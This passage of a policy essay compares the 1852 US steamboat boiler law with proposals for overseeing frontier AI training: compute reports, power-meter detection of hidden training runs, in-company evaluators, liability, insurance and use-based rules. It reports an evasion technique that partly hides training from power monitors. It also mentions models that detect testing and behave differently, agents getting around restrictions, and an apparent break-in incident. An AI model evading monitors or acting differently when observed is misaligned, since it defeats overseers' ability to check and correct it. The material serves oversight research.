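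Some records would be much simpler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year, to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. The total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies could take most of these figures from their billing and usage records.

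An inspector might also want a reading that does not depend on the company's records. In large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator was not trying to hide the training, their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

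They also tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, hiding runs this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) moved from simulation to real hardware, testing a monitor that uses a coil to measure the current flowing to an AI chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator was secretly training while the monitor was learning what permitted work looked like, it could miss hidden training later.

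These results are encouraging for an instrument at such an early stage. But a power meter only shows that training is happening, which is like knowing that a steamboat's fires are lit without knowing the boiler pressure.

To learn more, someone has to go inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work there continuously, with access similar to an employee's. They would check how the company monitors its own AI agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models behave deceptively at any stage of development. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

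AI companies have already tried outside inspection on a small scale. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators. These arrangements are voluntary, whereas the 1852 law required steamboats to be inspected.

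Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes phasing in a system of government permission for frontier training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval to begin. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors could later visit to verify them.

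*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could enforce such permission. The chips would not carry out a very large training run without a digital licence, which the developer would get by passing an audit. The licence could expire after a set time, like a steamboat's yearly certificate.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Only four would require an authority's approval before training, and only three would have inspectors re-run declared work.

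### The steamboat rules and their AI counterparts

The table pairs the main parts of the 1852 system with these proposals.

| 1852 system | Proposed AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and water gauges | Chip logs (Shavit); power meters (Kimpson and colleagues) | Partial: they record activity, not danger |
| Maximum working pressure | No agreed safe limit; compute thresholds only decide who has duties | None |
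| Yearly pressure test | Capability evaluations of checkpoints (Anderljung and colleagues) | Partial: no known safety margin |
| Fusible alloy | No device that reacts when a model becomes dangerous | None |
| Maker's stamp on iron plates | Directory of chips and owners (Shavit) | Close |
| Licensed engineers | Licences for companies or training runs, not for individuals | None |
| Engineers' duty to report defects | Whistleblower programmes (Baker and colleagues) | Partial: staff may report but need not |
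| Local inspectors | Chip inspectors (Shavit); evaluators inside companies (Charnock and colleagues) | Close |
| Supervising inspectors | Supervisory authority (Anderljung and colleagues) | Close |
| Inspection certificate | Approval before training (Belfield); expiring chip licences | Close |

The 1852 law most closely matches AI training oversight in its inspection system and paperwork. The most serious difference is that AI training has no equivalent of a boiler's safe limit, and even an accurate gauge is of little use without one. AI developers can set limits on test scores, but nobody has a calculation for AI training like the one that linked a boiler's diameter and plate thickness to its working pressure.

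AI training has no equivalent of the steamboat engineer's licence, but this gap would be easier to fill. A government could license the people in charge of large training runs and make them report safety problems or lose the licence, as Congress did with steamboat engineers. Deciding whom to license would be harder, since a frontier run involves many teams and no single person monitors all of it.

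### Would a mandate produce better instruments?

One objection is that many of these instruments are not ready. Supporters of a mandate can reply that steam gauges were not in general use either when Congress required them. Langlois and colleagues say that the 1852 law sped up their adoption, and cite Hunter's count of some 30 patents between 1850 and 1860 and almost none before. Their claim carries some weight because they are generally sceptical that federal regulation did much for steamboat safety.

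A mandate might help by creating demand for monitoring instruments. Borden had struggled to get gauges onto boats, but after the 1852 law an inventor with a better design could expect customers. AI developers already pay for tools that keep a training run from stalling, but they have much less reason to buy a tamper-proof recorder mainly to let an inspector check on them. Without a rule, there may never be much of a market for one.

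The patent count is weaker evidence than it appears. It starts two years before the law and does not separate out the patents that came afterwards. Locomotives and factories needed steam gauges too, so the law may not have prompted all of the later patents. A patent also does not show that a gauge worked well.

People already knew how to measure steam pressure, and the inventors' task was to make a gauge reliable and cheap enough for a riverboat. Counting chips, adding up compute and metering power are similar problems, and a mandate could plausibly speed up the work. Measuring how dangerous a half-trained model is may be a different kind of problem, because researchers still have to work out what to measure.

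## The case for research before mandates

The first federal money spent on boiler explosions paid for experiments. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting engineering and the trades, tested the common theories of why boilers burst and found several of them wrong, including one that blamed a gas boilers did not produce. If Congress had set rules in 1830, it might have required owners to guard against that gas. People who think it is too early to prescribe instruments for AI training worry about a similar mistake.

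### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst as the boat prepared to leave Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. Congress asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham how to prevent such accidents. According to Invention & Technology, Ingham sent two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them and said explosions were none of the government's business.

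That August, Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute had begun its own inquiry. The Institute could not afford experiments, so it was relying on questionnaires. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for scientific research.

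Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends and glass walls so that the experimenters could watch the water boil. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers in the water and the steam. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure how heat affected iron, steel and copper.

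The experimenters concluded that boilers did not explode in the way one popular theory claimed, with water splitting into hydrogen and oxygen on red-hot iron and the two gases then exploding. Witnesses had reported a blue flame just before some accidents, which seemed to fit the theory. But hot iron that splits water takes up the oxygen, leaving the hydrogen with nothing to burn in.

According to another theory, pumping water into an overheated boiler was fatal because the water would flash into steam at enormous pressure. When the experimenters injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they injected more. The pressure fell because turning water into steam takes a lot of heat, which the injected water drew from the steam already there.

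Johnson's work suggests that the flash theory was partly right. Johnson put red-hot iron into water and measured the steam. By Bernhardt's account, every nine pounds of iron produced about a pound of steam, which Johnson estimated could create a pressure of 906 psi in a typical boiler. Spraying water into hot steam lowered the pressure, but water washing back over red-hot flues might still be dangerous. This could happen when passengers crowded to one side of a boat, because the boilers on the high side drained and then refilled when the boat righted itself. Short accounts of the study tend to omit the result about red-hot iron.

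Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, Bache's group raised the pressure in a test boiler gradually until it exploded, and the blast was just as deadly. This result strengthened the case for requiring instruments, since an engineer with a gauge has time to notice a slow rise.

The group found that gauge cocks did not show the true water level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if the crew kept it free of sediment. The historian John Burke reported this in 1966, in a passage quoted in a thread about *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* on a forum for seafarers. A contributor to the thread explains that gauge cocks are hard to read because some of the water leaving a high-pressure boiler flashes into steam at the tap, and only an experienced person can tell it from steam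 that formed inside the boiler. The Institute had identified the better instrument more than a decade before most boats could use it.

France had required fusible plates on factory boilers since 1823. The Institute found that steam pressure forced some ingredients out of the plates' alloy, making it less dependable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where heat would reach it but pressure would not. The experimenters also found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover.

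The Franklin Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on metals in 1837. The researchers evidently did not see their work as a substitute for legislation, since the Institute recommended inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

### From 500 copies to 10,000

Few people on the rivers read the report. Langlois and colleagues found that only 500 copies were printed, apart from instalments in the Institute's journal. The report influenced the 1838 law, but ten years later, when Congress was debating how to fix that law, people were still confused about why boilers exploded.

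In the 1848 report on the steamboat law, Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, counted 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 that had killed 2,562 people. He also reprinted long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. The government printed 10,000 copies of the report in 1849, a year that Langlois and colleagues say was arguably a watershed in popular understanding of steam and of sound boiler design.

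They end with the stronger suggestion that the government may have improved safety more by funding and spreading research than by making rules. If they are right, a government worried about AI might do more good by paying for better tests and publishing the results than by sending inspectors.

The suggestion is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. Steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, before the experiments began, and most river men could not have read the results until the large printing of 1849. Safety did not improve immediately after that printing either. The rates and mileages in the paper's tables imply 256 deaths on the western rivers in 1850, the most since the year of the *Moselle*, and its statistical tests found no significant break in that year. This does not refute the suggestion, because knowledge takes time to spread. But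 the law followed the printing by only three years, so their effects are hard to separate.

Printing a report also does not make anyone read it. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who was nearby when the *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, wrote that its engineer had that same day turned away a boy selling a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman admired a safety device invented by the pamphlet's author, Cadwallader Evans, so his story may not be entirely reliable. Still, an engineer who had to satisfy a licensing board would have had more reason to buy the pamphlet.

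### Leveson's comparison with software

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992) used the history of boilers to criticise how engineers were putting computers in charge of aircraft, medical machines and nuclear plants. Leveson (1994) published a journal version, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted the paper.

According to Leveson, engineers quickly learned a lot about engines but understood little about what happened inside boilers. They added safety valves and fusible plugs, but the number of explosions kept rising, both because they did not understand the causes and because they had designed the devices for sensible, capable operators. Real crews had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices.

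Leveson's main example from software is N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same job and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random and rarely fail at the same moment. Suppose each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in only about three cases in a million (3 × 0.001²). But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If all three programs fail on the same inputs, the failure rate stays at one in a thousand despite the vote.

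When Leveson wrote, experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that errors would be independent. Most computerised systems on commercial aircraft used the technique anyway, and government agencies had certified systems because they used it. This example supports the research-first argument better than the boilers do, because officials had accepted a safety measure whose central assumption was probably false.

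Leveson also warned that a badly written standard can fail to reduce risk or even increase it. Manufacturers may feel no duty to go beyond the standard, responsibility can shift from them to an agency with less control over the product, and companies that sell a technique may help write it into the rules. Leveson preferred general criteria to prescribed methods, and wanted competent people to be personally responsible for the result.

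The boiler history supports research before mandates less firmly than Leveson implies. Explosions increased partly because traffic grew enormously, while the rate per mile was falling. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson wrote that engineers understood steam generation only well after the middle of the century, and that effective procedures then brought accident rates down quickly. Yet the earlier paper credits the 1852 law with reducing steamboat accidents. If both statements are true, Congress wrote a useful law before the science was complete.

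The 1852 law addressed Leveson's second cause as well as the first. Its licensing rules, tampering penalties and surprise visits were aimed at crews who might misuse the equipment, and Congress did not need a theory of steam to write them.

### Immature tests for AI

The tests that developers run on AI models have weaknesses that the Franklin Institute's committee might have recognised. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to score language models. Many claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to check whether a difference between two models' scores might be due to chance.

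The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use, and notes that some models can detect when they are being tested. Steamboat inspectors did not have this problem, because a boiler behaved the same way whether or not an inspector was on board.

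These findings make it risky to write a particular test into law. A law that required developers to stay under a set score on a named benchmark would depend on evidence that the score tracks real danger. It would also give developers a reason to train models to do well on that test and neglect others. Anderljung and colleagues held back from recommending licensing for a similar reason.

Governor Newsom asked for more evidence after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. A working group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report argued for basing AI policy on evidence, but it counted simulations, expert analysis and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened. It also favoured disclosure by developers, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system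 for reporting incidents. Most of those measures would need some legal force, so the report's position is much milder than "research first, rules later".

Governments have also begun to pay for research on measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and in 2024 released Inspect, free software that lets other researchers build and repeat evaluations. Its distribution is not limited by a print run, as the Franklin Institute's was by its 500 printed copies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, is responsible for similar work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for federal support for the science of evaluating AI.

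### Research under a mandate

Supporters of mandates can answer that the U.S. Congress pursued research and rules together. In June 1838, shortly before it passed the first steamboat law, Congress authorised the appointment of people to test inventions for preventing boiler explosions. In a *Special Message* of January 1839, President Van Buren sent the Senate a Navy report on those tests. In 1852 Congress went further and made gathering evidence part of the new inspectors' job.

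Some useful rules also did not depend on knowing what caused explosions. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council could not decide why boilers exploded, but it still recommended two safety valves, one of them locked, and a pressure test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The 1852 law included both ideas. A pressure test finds a weak boiler whether the damage comes from rust, bad iron or overheating, so an inspector can use one without knowing the cause.

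Low water is a similar case, because river men knew it was linked to explosions even when their explanations were wrong. Langlois and colleagues mention an 1832 bill that would have set up federally funded inspections and banned raising steam in a stopped boat without an adequate water supply. The bill addressed the main danger at the dock four years before the Franklin Institute reported, but it did not pass.

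AI evaluation may have fewer shortcuts like the boiler pressure test. An inspector who bursts a boiler at 165 psi knows that it was weak, but a model that passes a test for dangerous abilities may still have them. Some rules, however, do not depend on a good test. A developer can keep checkpoints and logs, report accidents and let outsiders examine a model even while researchers disagree about what the results mean.

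Research can also stall when nobody has to cooperate. Ingham's investigators met refusals in 1830. The following year a customs official, Charles Kinsey, tried repeatedly to inspect a steamboat in New York harbour and found the captain always absent or indisposed. Owners and crews returned many of the government's questionnaires incomplete. The duties to report and testify in the 1852 law must have produced information that people had withheld when cooperation was voluntary.

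Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make the same point about AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). A government that demands strong proof of danger before it acts needs evidence held largely by the companies it might regulate. The three researchers want early rules to focus on producing information, for example by making developers register their models and document what they do. Theirs is probably the best answer to the research-first view, because they accept that knowledge is poor and treat that as a reason for mandates that produce information.

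Delay also does harm. Sixteen years passed between the Franklin Institute's report and an effective law. The tables in Langlois and colleagues' paper imply 1,968 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1837 to 1852, though no law would have prevented all of them. For most of that time, Congress was not waiting for more experiments. Many members disliked interfering with private business, and by March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had reported on whether the 1838 law needed amending. Bernhardt, following the historian Louis Hunter, adds that disagreement among experts held legislation back, so research could become a reason to wait even after it had produced usable answers.

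The fusible alloy is the part of the 1852 law that best supports the research-first view. It was among the instruments the Franklin Institute had studied most closely, and Congress fixed its melting points to within ten pounds of pressure. The device the Treasury promoted for holding the alloy worked badly and had gone out of use by the early 1860s. Congress set no such detailed requirements for steam gauges and left inspectors free to change their minds as the gauges improved.

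## The case for liability, insurance and rules on use

For most of the nineteenth century, Britain left the safety of factory boilers to their owners, and most owners wanted to keep it that way. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, they told Parliament that boilers were changing so quickly that any standard would soon be out of date. They argued that owners already had good reason to prevent explosions, which ruined their property and reputation. They also said that they and their engineers knew far more about boilers than the scientists Parliament consulted.

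Opponents of official inspection of AI development argue along similar lines. Some would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Others would leave inspection to insurers, or would regulate the use of finished models but not their training. Supporters of one idea don't always accept the others, and some advocates of liability also want audits.

### Making the owner pay

According to Langlois and colleagues, Democrats in Congress tended to prefer penalties after an accident over official inspection before one. The 1838 presumption of negligence was typical of this approach.

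Few passengers sued, however, partly because many owners were too poor to be worth suing. Langlois and colleagues also blame attitudes to lawsuits at the time. Corporate ownership rarely protected owners from liability, since most boats belonged to partnerships or groups of part-owners, and even in 1860 corporations owned only 6.5 per cent of them. The presumption may also have made little difference, because the common law already held steamboat owners to a strict standard.

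The 1852 law kept liability and tied it to the new safety rules. This gave courts a clearer standard, because a passenger could point to a missing gauge or an overloaded valve. Passengers could also claim against the vessel itself, but that claim was worth much less if the boat had exploded.

The largest AI developers have far more money than a steamboat partnership did, so lawsuits might influence them more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that US negligence law already gives some force to voluntary AI standards. Its main precedent is a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and decided that a reasonable owner would have installed one.

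The same reasoning could have applied to steam gauges. Suppose an $80 steam gauge reduced the yearly chance of losing a $20,000 boat by half a percentage point. It would save an average of $100 a year (0.005 × $20,000), so leaving it off would be unreasonable even if no other boat had one.

For AI, Kierans and colleagues look to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A 2024 supplement suggests that developers make a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think a court would probably consider such a plan reasonable. A company without one would then be liable for any harm that resulted from not having it. By this reasoning, they add, many AI companies already appear to be breaching their duty of care.

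This is a prediction about how courts would rule. A defendant could fairly reply that NIST tells companies to apply the framework as best suits their needs, which does not read like a binding standard. An injured person would also have to show that the missing plan caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues recognise this problem in medicine, where it can be hard to tell whether a doctor or an AI system caused a patient's injury.

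The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such cases easier by letting courts order the providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care, unless the provider proved otherwise. This presumption was milder than the one in the 1838 law, which applied as soon as a boiler burst. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

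Kierans and colleagues want liability to work alongside inspection. They want developers to document a model's intended capabilities and risks before training, and auditors to examine its internal workings during development. Liability would give companies a reason to cooperate, because good records help a careful developer defend itself in court.

### Inspection by private companies

Britain's private system of boiler inspection began with William Fairbairn, the engineer who had measured the strength of boiler plates. In 1851 he told an inquest that an association should keep registers of boilers, perhaps under government control, but by 1853 he had ruled out government involvement. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, 271 steam users formally established what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association in January 1855. Fairbairn wanted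 it to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, the association's engineers inspected their boilers and advised them on repairs, but could not order them to do anything. The association refused to offer insurance because it thought compensation would make owners careless.

Many steam users wanted insurance, partly because an association that passed a bad boiler lost nothing when it burst. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found an insurance company. In 1864 the association gave in and began accepting financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded. By 1865 the insurance company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never exceeded about 2,000 that decade.

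The insurers were mainly selling inspection. Fressoz found that one company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it. Its premiums depended on the boiler's size and, above all, age. Insurers' engineers visited five times a year, went inside the boiler once, and tracked the corrosion. French state engineers came once a year, looked only at the outside, and mostly checked that the required devices were there.

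In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, compared with about 2 in every 10,000 insured British boilers. Inspection probably explains part of the difference, but careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance, and insurers could turn away bad boilers.

Insurers' incentives were not always good either. Bartrip found that steam users often bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, just to get a cheap inspection. With so little at risk, the insurer sometimes did not think the boiler worth inspecting.

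The first American boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866. According to Thomson's *Learning from Ignorance* (2013), Hartford inspected every boiler before insuring it and required further inspections to keep the policy in force.

Hartford's early prices also discouraged high pressure, which the 1852 law had limited directly. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, gives the example of an owner who insured two boilers for $750 each and the surrounding machinery and buildings for $2,500. At 80 psi the premium was 1 per cent of the $4,000 total, or $40 a year. At higher pressures it could rise to 1.5 per cent, or $60.

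By Fitch's time, boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. Inspectors still found many defects in boilers whose owners were paying for inspection. A table that Fitch reprinted from Hartford's magazine lists 178,992 defects found in 1915, nearly fifty years after Hartford opened, including 7,958 faulty pressure gauges and 1,489 overloaded safety valves.

### How well did private inspection work?

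Boiler explosions killed 617 people in Britain between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. A bill of 1869 would have made boiler inspection compulsory. Bartrip writes that private inspection bodies campaigned against it and that directors of one insurance company went to London to lobby members of Parliament. The bill failed. The chairman of the parliamentary committee that then studied the problem also sat on the Manchester association's committee.

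In 1871 the committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that inspection would make owners feel less responsible for safety. It recommended instead that the user of a burst boiler have to prove that the cause had been beyond his control. Parliament did not pass this proposal, which was close to the rule Congress had tried in 1838.

According to Hansard, the trade minister James Bryce told the House of Commons in 1895 that about one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. Bryce also said that nobody knew how many boilers there were, so the estimate was rough. Fressoz thinks insurers' inspections did lower the British rate from the 1870s, but that conclusion also depends on estimates of the number of boilers.

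Fressoz gives yearly rates of explosions and deaths for 1882–92. Dividing deaths by explosions shows how deadly the average explosion was:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

The American rate is consistent with *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It reports more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s, the society's first decade, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is roughly 20 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers.

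An American boiler was therefore about four times as likely to explode as a British one, and killed about twelve times as many people on average. These figures suggest that private inspection did little for a country's overall safety unless many owners bought it. About half of Britain's boilers were insured in the 1880s, while Fressoz says Hartford failed to attract enough customers to reduce the risk in the same way. The figures do not compare public with private inspection, because both countries relied heavily on private insurers for boilers on land.

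American boilers also did different work. Many powered remote sawmills, often with poor machinery and little supervision. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 American explosions in 1880, 47 of them in sawmills and other woodworking mills. Better insurance coverage might therefore not have closed the whole gap with Britain.

As early as 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for a law making boiler inspection compulsory on land, as the steamboat laws already did on water. Major changes came only after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905 and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect.

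According to Thomson, Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler inspection laws in the country after another explosion at a shoe factory in 1906. The mechanical engineers' society published a national code in 1914, and most states later made it law. American boiler safety thus came to depend on private expertise backed by public law, and insurers continued to employ inspectors.

### Could insurers inspect AI companies?

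Insurers could play a similar part in AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to check how well the customer controls the agent, just as boiler insurers had a reason to look for corrosion.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger role for government, modelled on its role in nuclear power. They propose that a federal body certify AI developers with good safety practices, and that a cap on liability could persuade companies to take part. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set such a cap for the US nuclear industry, equal to the most insurance the industry could get. Research on nuclear operators suggests that good records of how a company manages risk can make insurance easier to get.

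Insurance suits accidents that are common enough to count. A company that insured 10,000 boilers and saw two explosions a year could use that record to set its premiums. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the accidents that worry people most have not happened, so insurers have no similar record to use.

Suppose ten AI developers each go five years without a catastrophe, for a total of fifty company-years. If the true risk were 6 per cent a year for each company, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of that record (0.94⁵⁰). Insurers therefore could not use it to rule out risks much below that level. For a possible loss of $10 billion, a fair annual premium before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $600 million.

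Boiler insurers had a milder version of this problem. Fitch thought no one could predict when a catastrophe would come or what it would cost, and compared the task to forecasting earthquakes. The best protection was good inspection. Insurers could still do business because most explosions were small and their policies limited what they had to pay. For years they considered about $5,000 per boiler a proper average, but the Brockton explosion and fire destroyed an estimated $250,000 of property.

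A coverage limit protects the insurer but leaves someone else to bear the rest of the loss. The Price-Anderson Act has the same weakness, because a reactor can do more damage than the nuclear company has to pay for. For AI, private insurance looks most useful for everyday failures with a growing record of claims, and least useful for the disasters that lead people to propose inspecting training runs.

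### Regulating use instead of development

The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 for a different reason. Ng's 2024 article in *Time*, as summarised in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, argued that the bill would discourage open research and safety work without stopping misuse, because it targeted people who develop models instead of people who do harm with them. Ng has compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb. On this view, the law should address harmful uses of AI.

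Rules on development can also miss capable models. Lindsey gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, only 3 per cent of SB 1047's threshold, but which scored higher on one benchmark than frontier models released a few months earlier. A law against using AI for fraud would apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

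Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also point out that a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. A persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or for fraud. Email filters and banks may be better placed to catch the fraud, so the two want to strengthen defences like these.

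Their point about context is convincing even if AI spreads much faster than they expect. But it mainly concerns people who misuse a model. It applies less when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, because then there may be no criminal to deter.

### The Red Flag Act

People who worry about regulating too early often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act. It required each vehicle to have a crew of at least three and a person walking ahead with a flag. It limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, with fines of up to £10. Lindsey traces the act to accidents and to lobbying by railways and the owners of horse-drawn carriages.

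Parliament wrote the rules with steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the same rules later applied to much lighter cars. Parliament did not drop the flag requirement and raise the speed limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Many people have blamed the delay for Britain losing its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States.

The size of that harm is uncertain. Lindsey repeats the complaint but explicitly does not try to prove it. Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced their petrol engines and cars in Germany in the 1880s, so the law held back petrol cars for only about the last ten of its 31 years. It may have done more to discourage steam vehicles, which might otherwise have become smaller and lighter.

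The Red Flag Act is also an awkward example for people who want to regulate use instead of development. Most of the rules Lindsey describes governed how people drove vehicles, not how they built them. Parliament regulated use too early, and the rules became outdated.

France offers a better test of early rules on construction. It began regulating boilers in 1823, when it had only about two hundred steam engines and had not yet had a boiler accident. In 1828 the government set the minimum thickness of a boiler's plates by a formula:

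*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the boiler's diameter in centimetres, and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. For the standard American boiler of 1852, 42 inches across and working at 110 psi, the formula gives about 17 millimetres, nearly three times the thickness of the quarter-inch plate that Congress accepted.

French industrialists complained that the rule held them back, and the government dropped it in 1865. Fressoz doubts the rule did much damage. French boiler makers worried about British rivals whose prices were 30 to 40 per cent lower, but they blamed the gap on expensive raw materials and the larger scale of British workshops.

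The formula may even have encouraged a better design. It required thicker plates for wider boilers, which gave engineers a reason to heat water in narrow tubes instead. Julien Belleville's water-tube boiler became an international success, and Britain's Royal Navy was using it by the 1890s.

### Harm before release

A boiler is dangerous only when there is steam in it, so inspectors could test it cold before the boat carried passengers. Rules on water level and pressure covered most of what could go wrong afterwards. An AI system, however, may become dangerous while its developer is still building it.

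Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, including to help develop the next ones, without outsiders knowing. A law that covered only customers' use would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Supporters of use-based rules could answer that a company running its own model is also using it, and that the law could cover that use. But a regulator would need to know what was happening inside the company. It would have to require reports, rely on whistleblowers or send inspectors, which would bring back much of the oversight these rules were meant to avoid.

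Liability applies more easily to internal accidents, because a company whose systems were damaged could sue the developer whether or not the model was ever for sale. But a lawsuit can only provide money after the harm is done, and Kierans and colleagues are most concerned about disasters that would cost more than any company could pay.

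## Whether the 1852 law reduced explosions

Boiler explosions on the western rivers fell from about 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, once the 1852 law took effect, and deaths fell from about 238 to 10. It is hard to say how much of this decline the law caused, because river travel had been getting safer for decades.

### A failing system or an improving one

The historian John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* presented regulation as the answer to a system that had failed. In Burke's account, mounting deaths, public anger and the efforts of scientists and engineers slowly weakened many Americans' belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe, until Congress acted.

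In their 1994 draft replying to Burke, Langlois and colleagues accept that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect on explosions but deny that the earlier system was out of control. White disputes a different part of Burke's account, arguing that the laws came from fear of sudden, random death and that Americans' general view of regulation hardly changed. The laws could have reduced explosions whether or not White is right about why Congress acted.

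To estimate how dangerous the boats were, Langlois and two colleagues needed to know how much people travelled as well as how many died. One of the three, David Denault, had corrected newspaper and government reports of explosions against directories of western steamboats and lost vessels. He also updated other economists' estimates of person-miles (one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile).

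All these figures are approximate. Langlois and colleagues cite an older estimate of 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848, while the Commissioner of Patents had counted 2,562 for the same period. According to Bernhardt, Denault's review found 2,221 deaths for roughly the same years.

The draft gives explosions and deaths per million person-miles for each year from 1825 to 1860. Multiplying each rate by that year's travel gives the number of explosions or deaths. The table totals these counts for the eight years after the law and for each of the two eight-year periods before it.

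| Western rivers | 1837–44 | 1845–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-miles (billions) | 6.0 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
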